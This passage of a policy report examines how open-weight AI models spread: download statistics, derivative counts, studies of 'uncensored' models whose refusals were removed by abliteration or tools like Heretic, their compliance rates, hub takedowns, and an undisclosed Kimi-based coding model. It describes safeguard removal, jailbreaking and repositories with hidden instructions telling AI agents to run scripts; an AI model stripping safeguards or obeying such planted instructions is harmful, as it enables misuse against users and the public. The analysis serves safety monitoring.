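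Groups that convert other people's models into more convenient formats, mostly by quantizing them, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Among models created in the last year of the study, the biggest of these groups, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, while DeepSeek's own account had 9.6%. Downloads of a DeepSeek model from lmstudio-community are not counted on DeepSeek's page, so anyone tracking the model only there will miss them. Longpre and colleagues sometimes corrected for this by crediting a derivative's downloads to its original developer, which they call recursive attribution. This requires identifying the parent model, which the hub's metadata often omitted, so they paid people to check the most downloaded models.

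Download totals for all of Hugging Face are of little use in judging dangerous capabilities, because most downloads are of small models. In 2025 the mean size of a downloaded model was 20.8 billion parameters, but the median was 406 million, about 1/300 the size of gpt-oss-120b.

### Daily snapshots of the main language models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers far fewer models, concentrating on about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. It grew out of the ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for more open models from American developers. Lambert and Brand worked mostly from outside Hugging Face. Their software has recorded the public download counters every day since July 2025. For November 2023 to July 2025, they used figures that Hugging Face gave them for the leading developers, after removing suspicious spikes. They do not remove repeat downloads by the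 same user, because the public data does not allow it.

The report puts cumulative downloads of its 1,500 models at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier, though elsewhere it gives over 3 billion for the same models. The 2.04 billion figure can't be compared with the 2.2 billion reported by Longpre and colleagues to work out these models' share of all downloads, because the two counts cover different periods and define a download differently.

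For single models the figures are more useful. By 23 May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as any other model of between 100 and 250 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 led the class above that with 24.8 million. Small models get more downloads whatever their merits, since they are cheap to run and handy for software tests, so Lambert and Brand also compare each model with others of similar size and age:

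relative adoption = D(t) / D₁₀(t)

D(t) is the model's total downloads t days after release, and D₁₀(t) is the total at the same age for the tenth-placed model among the leaders of its size class. A score of 1 means the model is level with tenth place. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 19 after a week and about 20 after 180 days, so the early interest did not fade.

Lambert and Brand count a model as a derivative if it names one of the tracked models in its base_model field and has more than five downloads. They exclude copies in GGUF and in MLX, a format for Apple computers, because re-uploads for home use would otherwise far outnumber the fine-tunes. By these rules, 69% of the new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Alibaba's Qwen models and 11% on Meta's Llama. The download threshold is low, and they attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that met it.

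### A worked example with IBM's Granite

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the declared relationships across the whole hub. They collected the metadata of 1.86 million models, fetched the text of the model cards one by one, and used the uploaders' tags to connect parent models with their children. Some of the family trees are nearly 40 generations deep. The dataset is about 10 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, so a university group can survey everything uploaders have declared, though surveying the weights themselves would be a much bigger job.

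One of their examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. How popular it looks with people who modify models depends on what counts as a derivative:

| Counting rule | Derivatives of Granite 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Every declared descendant, over all generations | 146 |
| Models made directly from IBM's original | 18 |
| The same, without quantized copies | 5 |

Each figure is correct, and the largest is 29 times the smallest. Lambert and Brand's rules, which exclude copies by file format and by downloads, would probably give another number. The five fine-tunes are the best guide to how many people have tried to train the original model further, since quantizing is meant to leave its abilities unchanged. But the 13 quantized copies are a better guide to who can run the model, because these versions fit on cheap hardware. Leaving them out gives a cleaner count of modifications, but that count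 should not be used to measure reach.

Both kinds of count matter for a claim that a model cannot do something. Most possible counterexamples to such a claim are fine-tunes. Only two of Granite's 18 children had descendants of their own, and both were fine-tunes. A quantized copy rarely adds abilities, but it makes the model accessible to more people who might add them.

Laufer and colleagues also found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards that describe themselves as automatically generated. Someone searching these cards for a model trained on virology papers, for example, would depend on descriptions that many uploaders never wrote. Of roughly 320,000 parent-and-child pairs, 15% had different licences, and the changes tended to loosen the terms, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence. Uploaders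 who ignore a licence may also be unreliable in filling in the base_model field.

The trees contain only relationships that somebody declared. If a developer released each size of a model as an original, the trees also treat those sizes as separate families, which makes the developer's overall influence look smaller than it is.

### How quickly fine-tunes accumulate

New models tend to attract a burst of fine-tuning soon after release, followed by a long decline. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, noticed that citations of scientific papers follow a similar course and borrowed a formula from that field. They predict the total number of fine-tunes t months after release as

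c(t) = e^(λ · Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as t grows. λ sets how many fine-tunes the model will eventually have, μ how soon they arrive, and σ how spread out they are over time. Bhandari and colleagues estimated the three parameters separately for each model.

They describe the fit as good for most models, but it failed outright for ten of the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, including several versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Some of the successful fits are not credible. As t grows, the formula approaches e^λ − 1. The estimate of λ for Qwen1.5-0.5B is 21.2, which implies that it will eventually have about 1.7 billion fine-tunes, while the hub has about three million models of every kind.

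A download forecast was also wrong. From the first 20 days of data on DeepSeek-R1, Bhandari and colleagues predicted 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand's figure for 16 months after release is 24.8 million, about a fiftieth of the forecast. The two teams handle download counts differently, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The general pattern of burst and decline is more believable than the forecasts. So is the finding that 52 of 4,121 parent models had 80% of the fine-tunes. A small team could therefore watch most of the declared fine-tuning by following a few dozen families.

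Hobbyists and companies do most of their public fine-tuning of a model in the first months after release, when bringing it up to a dangerous level costs the most. An inability claim is most likely to fail later, after that cost has fallen and many of the people who would have posted derivatives have moved on to newer models.

### What the counts miss

| What happens | Effect on the original model's page |
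|---|---|
| A software test fetches the model every night | Downloads rise every night, with no new users |
| A cloud company keeps its own copy for customers | Downloads may rise by one |
| Someone gets the model from ModelScope or the Ollama library | None |
| Someone downloads a mirror or a quantized copy from another account | None |
| Someone passes the weights on privately | None |
| Someone fine-tunes the model and keeps the result | None |
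| Someone runs a downloaded copy every day for a year | None, if the software does not contact the hub |

The error in the first row inflates the count, and the others leave out people or activity. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, since repeat downloads inflate the counts of small models most, while people tend to use the biggest models through a cloud company.

Lambert and Brand acknowledge most of these problems. They respond that other usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same broad trends, which is a fair defence of using downloads to judge whether Chinese or American models are ahead. But downloads can miss even widespread use of a model. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was producing 27.2% of the text from leading open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Its Hugging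 Face downloads showed nothing comparable. A single group retraining a model in secret would be far harder to detect than use on this scale.

### What a download count can say about an inability claim

The number of downloads gives a rough idea of how many people could be trying to refute an inability claim. This helps in judging how much it means that nobody has announced a success, though the number has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

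Suppose the claim is false, so that some affordable modification does make the model dangerous. The expected number of successes that become public is

V = N × a × s × r

where N is the number of people with a usable copy, a is the share of them who make a serious attempt, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and r is the chance that a success becomes public. Download counts bear only on N, and not very precisely.

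To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten million people have copies and one in a million makes a serious attempt, for ten attempts in total. If each has a one-in-ten chance of working, about one succeeds, and if one success in ten becomes public, V is 0.1. About 90% of the time, no success would become public, even though the claim was false and someone had probably refuted it in private.

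With ten times as many people, V rises to 1 and the chance of seeing nothing falls to about 37%. Seeing nothing is then more informative, but only if the added people are as skilled and as likely to try as the earlier ones. Downloads by servers running nightly tests don't meet either condition. Hardly any of the 37.8 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b can have gone to someone like the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined. People who succeed at something dangerous also have good reason to keep quiet, so r may be much lower than one in ten.

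Counts of derivatives come a little closer to measuring attempts, because each fine-tune is evidence that someone changed the weights. But most fine-tunes have nothing to do with biology or hacking, and a copy that has only lost its refusals does not refute the claim. Someone would have to test the derivatives to find out whether any of them reaches the dangerous score.

Download figures are much more useful for deciding which models to put through such a test first, and for seeing how little time a developer has to reverse a release. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was downloaded 822,000 times in its first week. Some of these must have been repeat requests, but if Alibaba had discovered a serious problem on the eighth day, it would have been far too late to contain it by taking down the page.

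### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Both big measurement projects needed data from Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues could remove repeat downloads only because they had the internal logs, and their paper's public dashboard uses less precise data. Lambert and Brand got their download history up to July 2025 from the company. An outsider can record the public counters from now on but cannot reconstruct a model's earlier download history.

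In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will ‘Remain an Open Platform’*, notes that Hugging Face had recently turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it did not want a single dominant investor. Hugging Face's executives had also called its neutrality a strength. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang has promised that developers will remain free to choose their models, cloud providers and chips.

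Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not yet complete, and regulators still have to approve it. *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (Tech.eu, 2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. In late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). As of 29 October, the department had not announced a challenge or a formal second request for information (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*).

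Huang's promise covers what developers can use but not who may study the download logs. Nvidia also publishes its own models, the Nemotron series, and Lambert and Brand counted 30.7 million downloads of them between August 2025 and late March 2026. If the sale goes through, the most detailed record of how models spread will belong to a company that competes with the other developers in it. Nvidia may well keep sharing data with researchers, and it has the money to improve the counters. Still, outside groups would be wise to keep taking their own daily snapshots of the public counters, because those are the only part of the record they can collect without the owner's cooperation, and the owner could stop publishing them.

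## Counting models with their safety training removed

People who remove a model's refusals usually want others to find the result, so they put a word such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in its name. Three studies have used these names to count such models on Hugging Face. Their headline totals are 3,471, 8,608 and 11,598, which differ mostly because the studies counted different things.

### The 10a Labs count

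The most recent of the three is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The researchers searched for 43 terms that strongly suggest safety removal and 12 that suggest it only in context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. They also went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They collected 17,727 repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026 and used GPT-5, a hosted OpenAI model, to sort them into five classes.

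| Class | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy of an uncensored model | 8,164 |
| Merge | 547 |
| Dataset for making models harmful | 178 |
| False positive | 5,367 |

An "original" is the first upload of a modified model, such as a version of Google's Gemma with the refusals removed. If another account publishes a quantized version of it, that is a compressed copy.

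The producers and redistributors of these models are mostly different people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that produce originals and at least 1,011 that redistribute them, and only 24% of the producers do both. Most producers (61%) published a single model. Redistribution is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 36% of them and takes requests from the public.

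Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the number varies a lot. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other accounts made about 1,800 copies of them, more than nine per original. Without huihui-ai, the average falls to about 1.9.

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally. A free tool called Heretic then automated the work. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

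Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Its users made a little over half of the new originals, which leaves about 150 a month, well above the old rate of 89. Some of these may be Heretic models too, since 21% of all originals carry no sign of the technique used. The true rise may also be smaller than it looks, because any model that disappeared before 10a Labs collected its data is missing from the count, and this probably affects 2024 more than 2026. Uploaders also often tag models with the tool's name, which makes them easier to find than older models with vaguer labels.

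### Applications on GitHub

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous and none as harmless, although 16% of all the applications process documents.

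*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower share. Two security professionals spent seven days reading the descriptions and code of GitHub projects and agreed on 229 that use an uncensored model. They judged 14 of these (6%) malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling, and thought most of the rest had benign purposes. People may have written more hacking tools by the time of the later 10a Labs search, which could explain some of the gap. But the 25% also depends on a broad definition and a machine's judgment, so it is best treated as an upper estimate.

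Neither figure measures harm. Many GitHub projects have no users besides their author, and the 1,643 applications average about seven stars each (a star is a user's bookmark).

People were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. 10a Labs links the acceleration to the Ollama library, which lets a user install a model with one command. Of the applications' description files, 43% mention Ollama and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Dolphin, an older family of uncensored models that Ollama offers, is used in 30% of the applications. Developers seem to have picked whatever was easiest to install, so the number of new uncensored models can jump without a jump in their use.

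### Errors in the count

10a Labs did not measure its classifier's precision (the share of counted models that belong in the count) or its recall (the share of all such models that the count includes). Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human judgments. Anyone who had both numbers could correct the total:

true number = number counted × precision / recall

If precision were 80% and recall 90%, the 3,471 originals would correspond to about 3,090 real ones. If precision were 90% and recall 50%, they would correspond to about 6,250. These rates are invented, but both pairs are plausible, so the total indicates little more than the order of magnitude.

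The search also left out ModelScope, the Chinese code site Gitee, private repositories and direct downloads. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, which cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese searches.

### Why the three totals differ

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 text-generating models on Hugging Face whose name, tags or description matched a list of keywords, and kept doubtful cases. The list includes "roleplay", so some of these may be role-playing models with their refusals intact.

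Lin and colleagues used a broader definition, counting any model without effective safeguards, including models that never had any. Their most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has about 20 million downloads, and its developer published it without safety training.

The main reason the totals differ is simpler. The figure of 3,471 leaves out compressed copies, and the other two include them. Separating the compressed copies in all three studies brings the numbers much closer together:

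| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of data collection | 9 September 2025 | 1 July 2025 | Early March 2026 |
| Earliest models | No start date | March 2022 | January 2024 |
| All models counted | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Compressed copies | At least 4,609 | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Everything else | At most 3,999 | 2,951 | 4,018 |

The last figure for 10a Labs combines the originals and the merges. The remaining agreement is partly luck, because the studies cover different periods and define their subject differently. Still, the difference between 3,471 and 11,598 does not show that the number of these models has fallen by two-thirds.

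*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models had tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". This is lower than the 10a Labs total from four months earlier, probably because it covers only models with those tags.

All these totals are small next to the hub's three million or more models. The 12,182 models that 10a Labs counted are about 0.4% of that number. Download counts are also modest. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads of models with their safety training removed, roughly as many as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular small model, had alone.

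The studies disagree about how much compressed copies matter. 10a Labs regards a model that nobody has compressed and mirrored as practically unavailable to application developers at scale. In Sokhansanj's data, models labelled as quantized had only 10.1% of the downloads. That share looks too low, since mradermacher, which specialises in compressed copies, had 21.5% by itself. The likely cause is missing labels. The data also exclude downloads from Ollama.

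### What keyword searches miss

A keyword search finds models whose makers describe them as uncensored. Lin and colleagues tried to find more by following the links between models and the datasets used to train them. One model's description, for instance, left out whether it had safeguards but named a training dataset full of toxic text. The researchers trained a program on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and 1,218 known to have safeguards, and it learned to label a model partly from the labels of related models.

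In tests on models with known labels, this program was right 99% of the time and keyword matching 74%. The paper also reports a recall of 74% for keyword matching. This is probably the average recall over two groups of the same size, which equals accuracy, rather than the share of uncensored models that a keyword search finds.

The 99% figure only measures how well the program recognises models that somebody had already declared uncensored, because the known uncensored models came from a directory of such models and from uploaders' own "uncensored" tags. The researchers also collected most of the 17,104 models they examined through keyword searches, so their method improves the sorting of search results but can't find many models that the searches didn't return.

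All three counts miss models with neutral names, models on other hubs and unpublished models. Keyword counts are most complete for models uploaded by hobbyists who want an audience. Someone preparing a serious attack could download a refusal-removed copy without uploading anything, or make one privately.

Keyword searches also pick up malicious repositories with misleading names. In November 2026, a security researcher found five repositories on Hugging Face with malicious files. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), two contained a Windows trojan and three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. At least four of the five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, apparently as bait.

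### How much more often modified models comply

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. In a sample of 300 answers, GPT-5's grades matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. Lin and colleagues gave 55 requests to 106 models, and counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases.

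| Comparison | Complied before or without modification | Complied after modification |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj, all models | 19.2% | 80.0% |
| Lin and colleagues, all models | 23.1% | 69.3% |
| Same study, abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Same study, training on harmful data or data without refusals | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Same study, merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Same study, compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

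The last four rows are the most useful because they compare modified models with the models they came from. Abliteration and retraining made models far more compliant. Merging and compression changed little, because the people doing it mostly started from models that were already uncensored. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for Sokhansanj's modified models, from an earlier version of the paper.)

Many of the requests have little to do with the dangers that inability claims are about. Some of Sokhansanj's requests test compliance with Chinese regulations, and one asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Others ask for phishing scripts or drug recipes. A high score on these requests shows that a model has mostly stopped refusing, but not that its answers would help anyone do serious damage.

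The way researchers detect refusals also affects the result. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) scored 71,926 responses with both a search for stock phrases and a classifier trained to recognise refusals. The phrase search gave a refusal rate of 43.3% and the classifier gave 35.0%, and the two disagreed on about a quarter of the responses. Lin and colleagues relied on phrases, so they may have understated how compliant the modified models were.

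An unmodified model's refusals can also be weak, so an attacker may not need a copy with its safety training removed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past one recent open-weight model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

### How much ability a modified model loses

Removing refusals changes some of the weights that a model uses for everything else, so it might damage the model's abilities. Severe damage would leave the public copies compliant but not very useful. Sokhansanj concludes that an attacker doesn't have to choose between ability and compliance. The evidence is that only 0.6% of the modified models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, but a model can become worse at chemistry and still write fluent sentences.

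Direct tests of ability mostly support the same conclusion. Across 42 modified models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the average change in test scores ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. The models whose ordinary text differed most from the original model's tended to lose the most. Nearly all the modified models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, which is one reason people with no bad intentions want them.

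Easy questions can miss a small loss of ability, so *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) includes school mathematics problems. A small error early in a calculation can make every later step wrong, whereas a slightly impaired model can often still recall a fact or choose the most likely ending to a story.

The most relevant measurement for a claim that a model is unable to do something comes from *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, which tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 20 harmless chemistry tasks. The original model scored 0.87 on average, and a copy with its refusals removed scored 0.81. Further training raised the refusal-removed copy's score by about 0.60, to 1.41, which is ten times the drop from removing refusals.

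A laboratory that tests a popular uncensored copy gets a lower bound on C(B), the best score that any modification within budget B can reach. The copy is probably a few points below the original model in ability, and may be much further below what an attacker could reach with specialist training.

Such a copy can also behave differently in ways unrelated to safety. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared two of huihui-ai's models with their originals on a task of betting on rises and falls. The modified models bet on a rise 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points more often and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. One became less confident than its original and the other more confident. These shifts matter to testers who rely on a model's stated confidence, even though they aren't gains or losses of ability.

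### What the count means for an inability claim

A rising count of uncensored copies does not weaken a well-made inability claim, because such a claim already assumes that attackers have removed the model's refusals, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss.

The situation is different if a developer relies on refusals. If the developer claims that a model will not help with a biological weapon, whatever anyone does to it, the first working uncensored copy refutes the claim. If the developer claims that the model *cannot* help, and the evidence is that it declined every request in testing, the first such copy invalidates that evidence, though the claim may still be true. Developers may be tempted to rely on refusals because they have few alternatives. The UK AI Security Institute lists refusal training among the few techniques that remain after publication.

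Heretic changed less than it appears from the monthly figures, because removing refusals already took little effort. Automating the process mainly helps people with no technical skill, who could already download a model someone else had modified.

The headline totals also contain little information about the most capable models. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a convenient size for home computers. A monitor learns less about dangerous ability from a hundred uncensored copies of a model that small than from one heavily retrained copy of a much larger model.

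A narrower count would be more useful. Lin and colleagues found 413 models that their makers describe as suited to offensive cybersecurity, and 390 described as suited to medical advice and anatomy. Some of these makers had trained their models on specialist material, which can raise C(B). However, the descriptions are advertising, and nobody appears to have tested whether the models are better at hacking or biology than the models they were built from.

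Testing the 413 cybersecurity models would be feasible. The paper estimates that a model takes at least ten minutes to install. At that rate, one machine would need more than 13 years to install all 700,000 models that the hub held in mid-2024, but about three days to install the cybersecurity models. Testing them would take longer than installing them, but a laboratory could start with the largest.

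### Whether a hub can take a model back

Hugging Face's rules do not make clear whether uncensored models are allowed. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and another on content that attempts to generate malicious code. An uncensored model can write malware even if its maker did not design it to.

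Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing the safety training just turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but distinguishes that from distributing the results to everyone. Both points seem right to me within limits, and they concern different people. Taking copies off the hub would inconvenience casual users but barely hinder a well-funded attacker.

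Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists several options short of deleting a flagged model: making it less visible, asking its owner to restrict access or make it private, and disabling access. Lin and colleagues report that the company acts mainly on complaints. They found that only 16.5% of the uncensored models carried the hub's "not for all audiences" label.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as abliterated for offensive cyber use. In November, Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same account still on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts were openly marketing models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

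A larger removal affected Triangle104, the second-biggest redistributor in the 10a Labs study, with 936 compressed copies. The account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs does not say who removed them or why, so either Hugging Face or the owner may have done it. It says that copies of the models persist elsewhere, which is likely, since Triangle104 was repackaging other people's originals. But it does not say how many of the 936 still have an equivalent online. Anyone with the list could check, and the result would be the best available measure of what removing a big redistributor achieves.

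10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply because action against three accounts would affect half the compressed copies that exist today. But compressing a model is routine, so another account can replace those copies as long as the originals stay up.

The malware case from November shows more exactly what a takedown reaches. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, which had 2,428 downloads between them according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the files still available from Ollama, with 173 downloads. The file's hash, a digital fingerprint, matched the malicious original. People who had already downloaded the files also still had them. These copies remained even though nobody defended the content and Hugging Face acted within days.

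Hashes can identify exact copies of a file, but they fail once someone quantizes the model again or changes a single number in it. Uncensored models spread mostly through such altered copies. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to other platforms, so taking a model down from one hub would often leave a copy elsewhere.

### What happens to the public record

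When a model's page disappears, its description, download count and declared parent usually disappear too. Later surveys of the hub will miss the model, and the record survives only if somebody saved a copy.

One of the 20 modified models that Sokhansanj tested came from the account Triangle104, whose copies have since vanished, so nobody can download it from the original address to repeat the test. But Sokhansanj had published the list of repositories and the models' responses, and 10a Labs had already recorded the account's 936 copies. A survey that began a month later might have missed this account, the second-largest redistributor.

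Civitai, another model-sharing site, deleted at least 50,000 image models designed to imitate real people. Two researchers had copied Civitai's listings before the deletion. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how a reporter used their spreadsheet of the deleted models to find thousands of them on Hugging Face.

Disabling a model preserves more of the record than deleting it. KIberblick could still confirm through Hugging Face's programming interface that the five malware repositories existed and were disabled. A hub could also keep a short public entry for every model it removes, with the name, parent, file hashes, final download count and reason for removal. This would let researchers search for surviving copies without giving anyone the weights.

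Removals can also make future counts less reliable by changing how uploaders label their models. Hugging Face took down the GLM-5.3 version that had its offensive purpose in its name and left up the one that didn't. Uploaders who notice this have a reason to choose blander names. A keyword search would then find fewer uncensored models even if people were publishing just as many.

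## Cursor's Composer 2 and derivatives that do not name their source

A company can build a product on someone else's open-weight model, give the result a new name and keep the new weights on its own servers. The derivative then has no page on a model hub, no declared parent and nothing in its name that identifies the original. One such derivative was Composer 2, the main coding model in the programming tool Cursor. Cursor's maker, the American company Anysphere, launched it in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

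### How outsiders identified Composer 2

According to AI Engineering's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Anysphere's marketing described further training of a "base model" followed by reinforcement learning, but did not say whose base model it was. A developer called Fynn noticed the identifier kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast while debugging Cursor's programming interface and posted the discovery on X. "kimi-k2p5" stands for Kimi K2.5, "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" is probably a date.

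Moonshot's staff then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes, and found it identical to Kimi's. This match is weaker evidence than the identifier, since anyone can reuse a published tokenizer in a model they train from scratch. But the tokenizer would have been harder to remove than the identifier, which Anysphere could have renamed in a minute, because changing a finished model's tokenizer usually means retraining part of the model.

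On 20 March Moonshot confirmed the connection in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team and said Anysphere used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Anysphere also confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised clearer information about the origins of future models, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

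The arrangement was legitimate, and at least one outside company, Fireworks AI, must have known about it, because it supplied the training service. But the public learned of it only because Anysphere had left a revealing name in its software.

Anysphere said in its defence that it had changed the model a great deal. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, said only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. By that figure, Anysphere used about three times as much computing on the model as Moonshot had. The next version, Composer 2.5, came out in May on the same Kimi K2.5 weights. handyai's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Anysphere's share of the computing at 85%, or between five and six times Moonshot's.

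These figures describe effort, not how much the model changed. Reinforcement learning can use a lot of computing to produce practice answers while changing the weights fairly little.

Anysphere may not need Moonshot's weights for much longer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is training new models from scratch. If it releases one, some people will want to check that it wasn't derived from an undisclosed model.

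### The House investigation

On 29 April 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes their first two letters, one to Anysphere about Composer 2 and one to Airbnb about its use of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that both letters asked how the companies used Chinese models, why they chose them and what contact they had with the developers.

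In July the chairmen sent a similar letter to DoorDash, the food delivery company. By then they were also asking how companies repackage Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

The committees published their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. Its first finding is that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that "much of that use is hard to track". The report also covers other subjects, from Chinese state subsidies to breaches at South Korean banks, and the main risk it describes is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese technology. In the foreword, on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, the chairmen compare the open-weight models with Huawei telecoms equipment. An engineer can find a radio on a tower and remove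 it, but a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

Airbnb told the committees that one Qwen model powers an assistant for guests and hosts that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and that another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash said it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that cost at least $5,000 each to run, or at least $125,000 altogether. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. As IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out, spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely businesses use the models.

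Download counts are no better for this purpose because they would not reflect the roughly 330,000 items that Airbnb's models process each day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees put Chinese models' share of downloads from the leading hub at 41% over the preceding year. The April letter to Anysphere cited a reported estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads had grown from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, but neither figure shows which products contain the models.

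The committees learned more than they could have from download counts because they could ask companies directly, and all three companies provided documents and briefings. However, examining the three took seven months, and the committees began with two whose use of Chinese models was already public. Airbnb had praised Qwen as "fast and cheap". The investigation therefore provides good detail on these companies but does not estimate how many others have a hidden Chinese model in their products.

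### Asking companies to list their models

The report makes 12 recommendations, some under the heading "Know What Is Running". The two most relevant to undisclosed parent models are a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, both listed in Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. An AI bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components, would help buyers identify the models behind the product and trace their origins.

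The Trump administration has considered a simpler measure that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post from 18 November.

A bill of materials would have worked well for Composer 2, since Anysphere knew exactly which model it had started from, but it works less well for a company that buys a model from a supplier who bought it from someone else. If one supplier leaves out the parent model, every later bill of materials will be wrong. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several countries, which makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. An attacker who retrains a model in private will also not file a bill of materials.

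Buyers and regulators would also need a way to check the inventories they receive. Researchers have developed several tests for an undisclosed parent model, which differ mainly in how much access they require to the suspect model.

### Finding a parent in the weights

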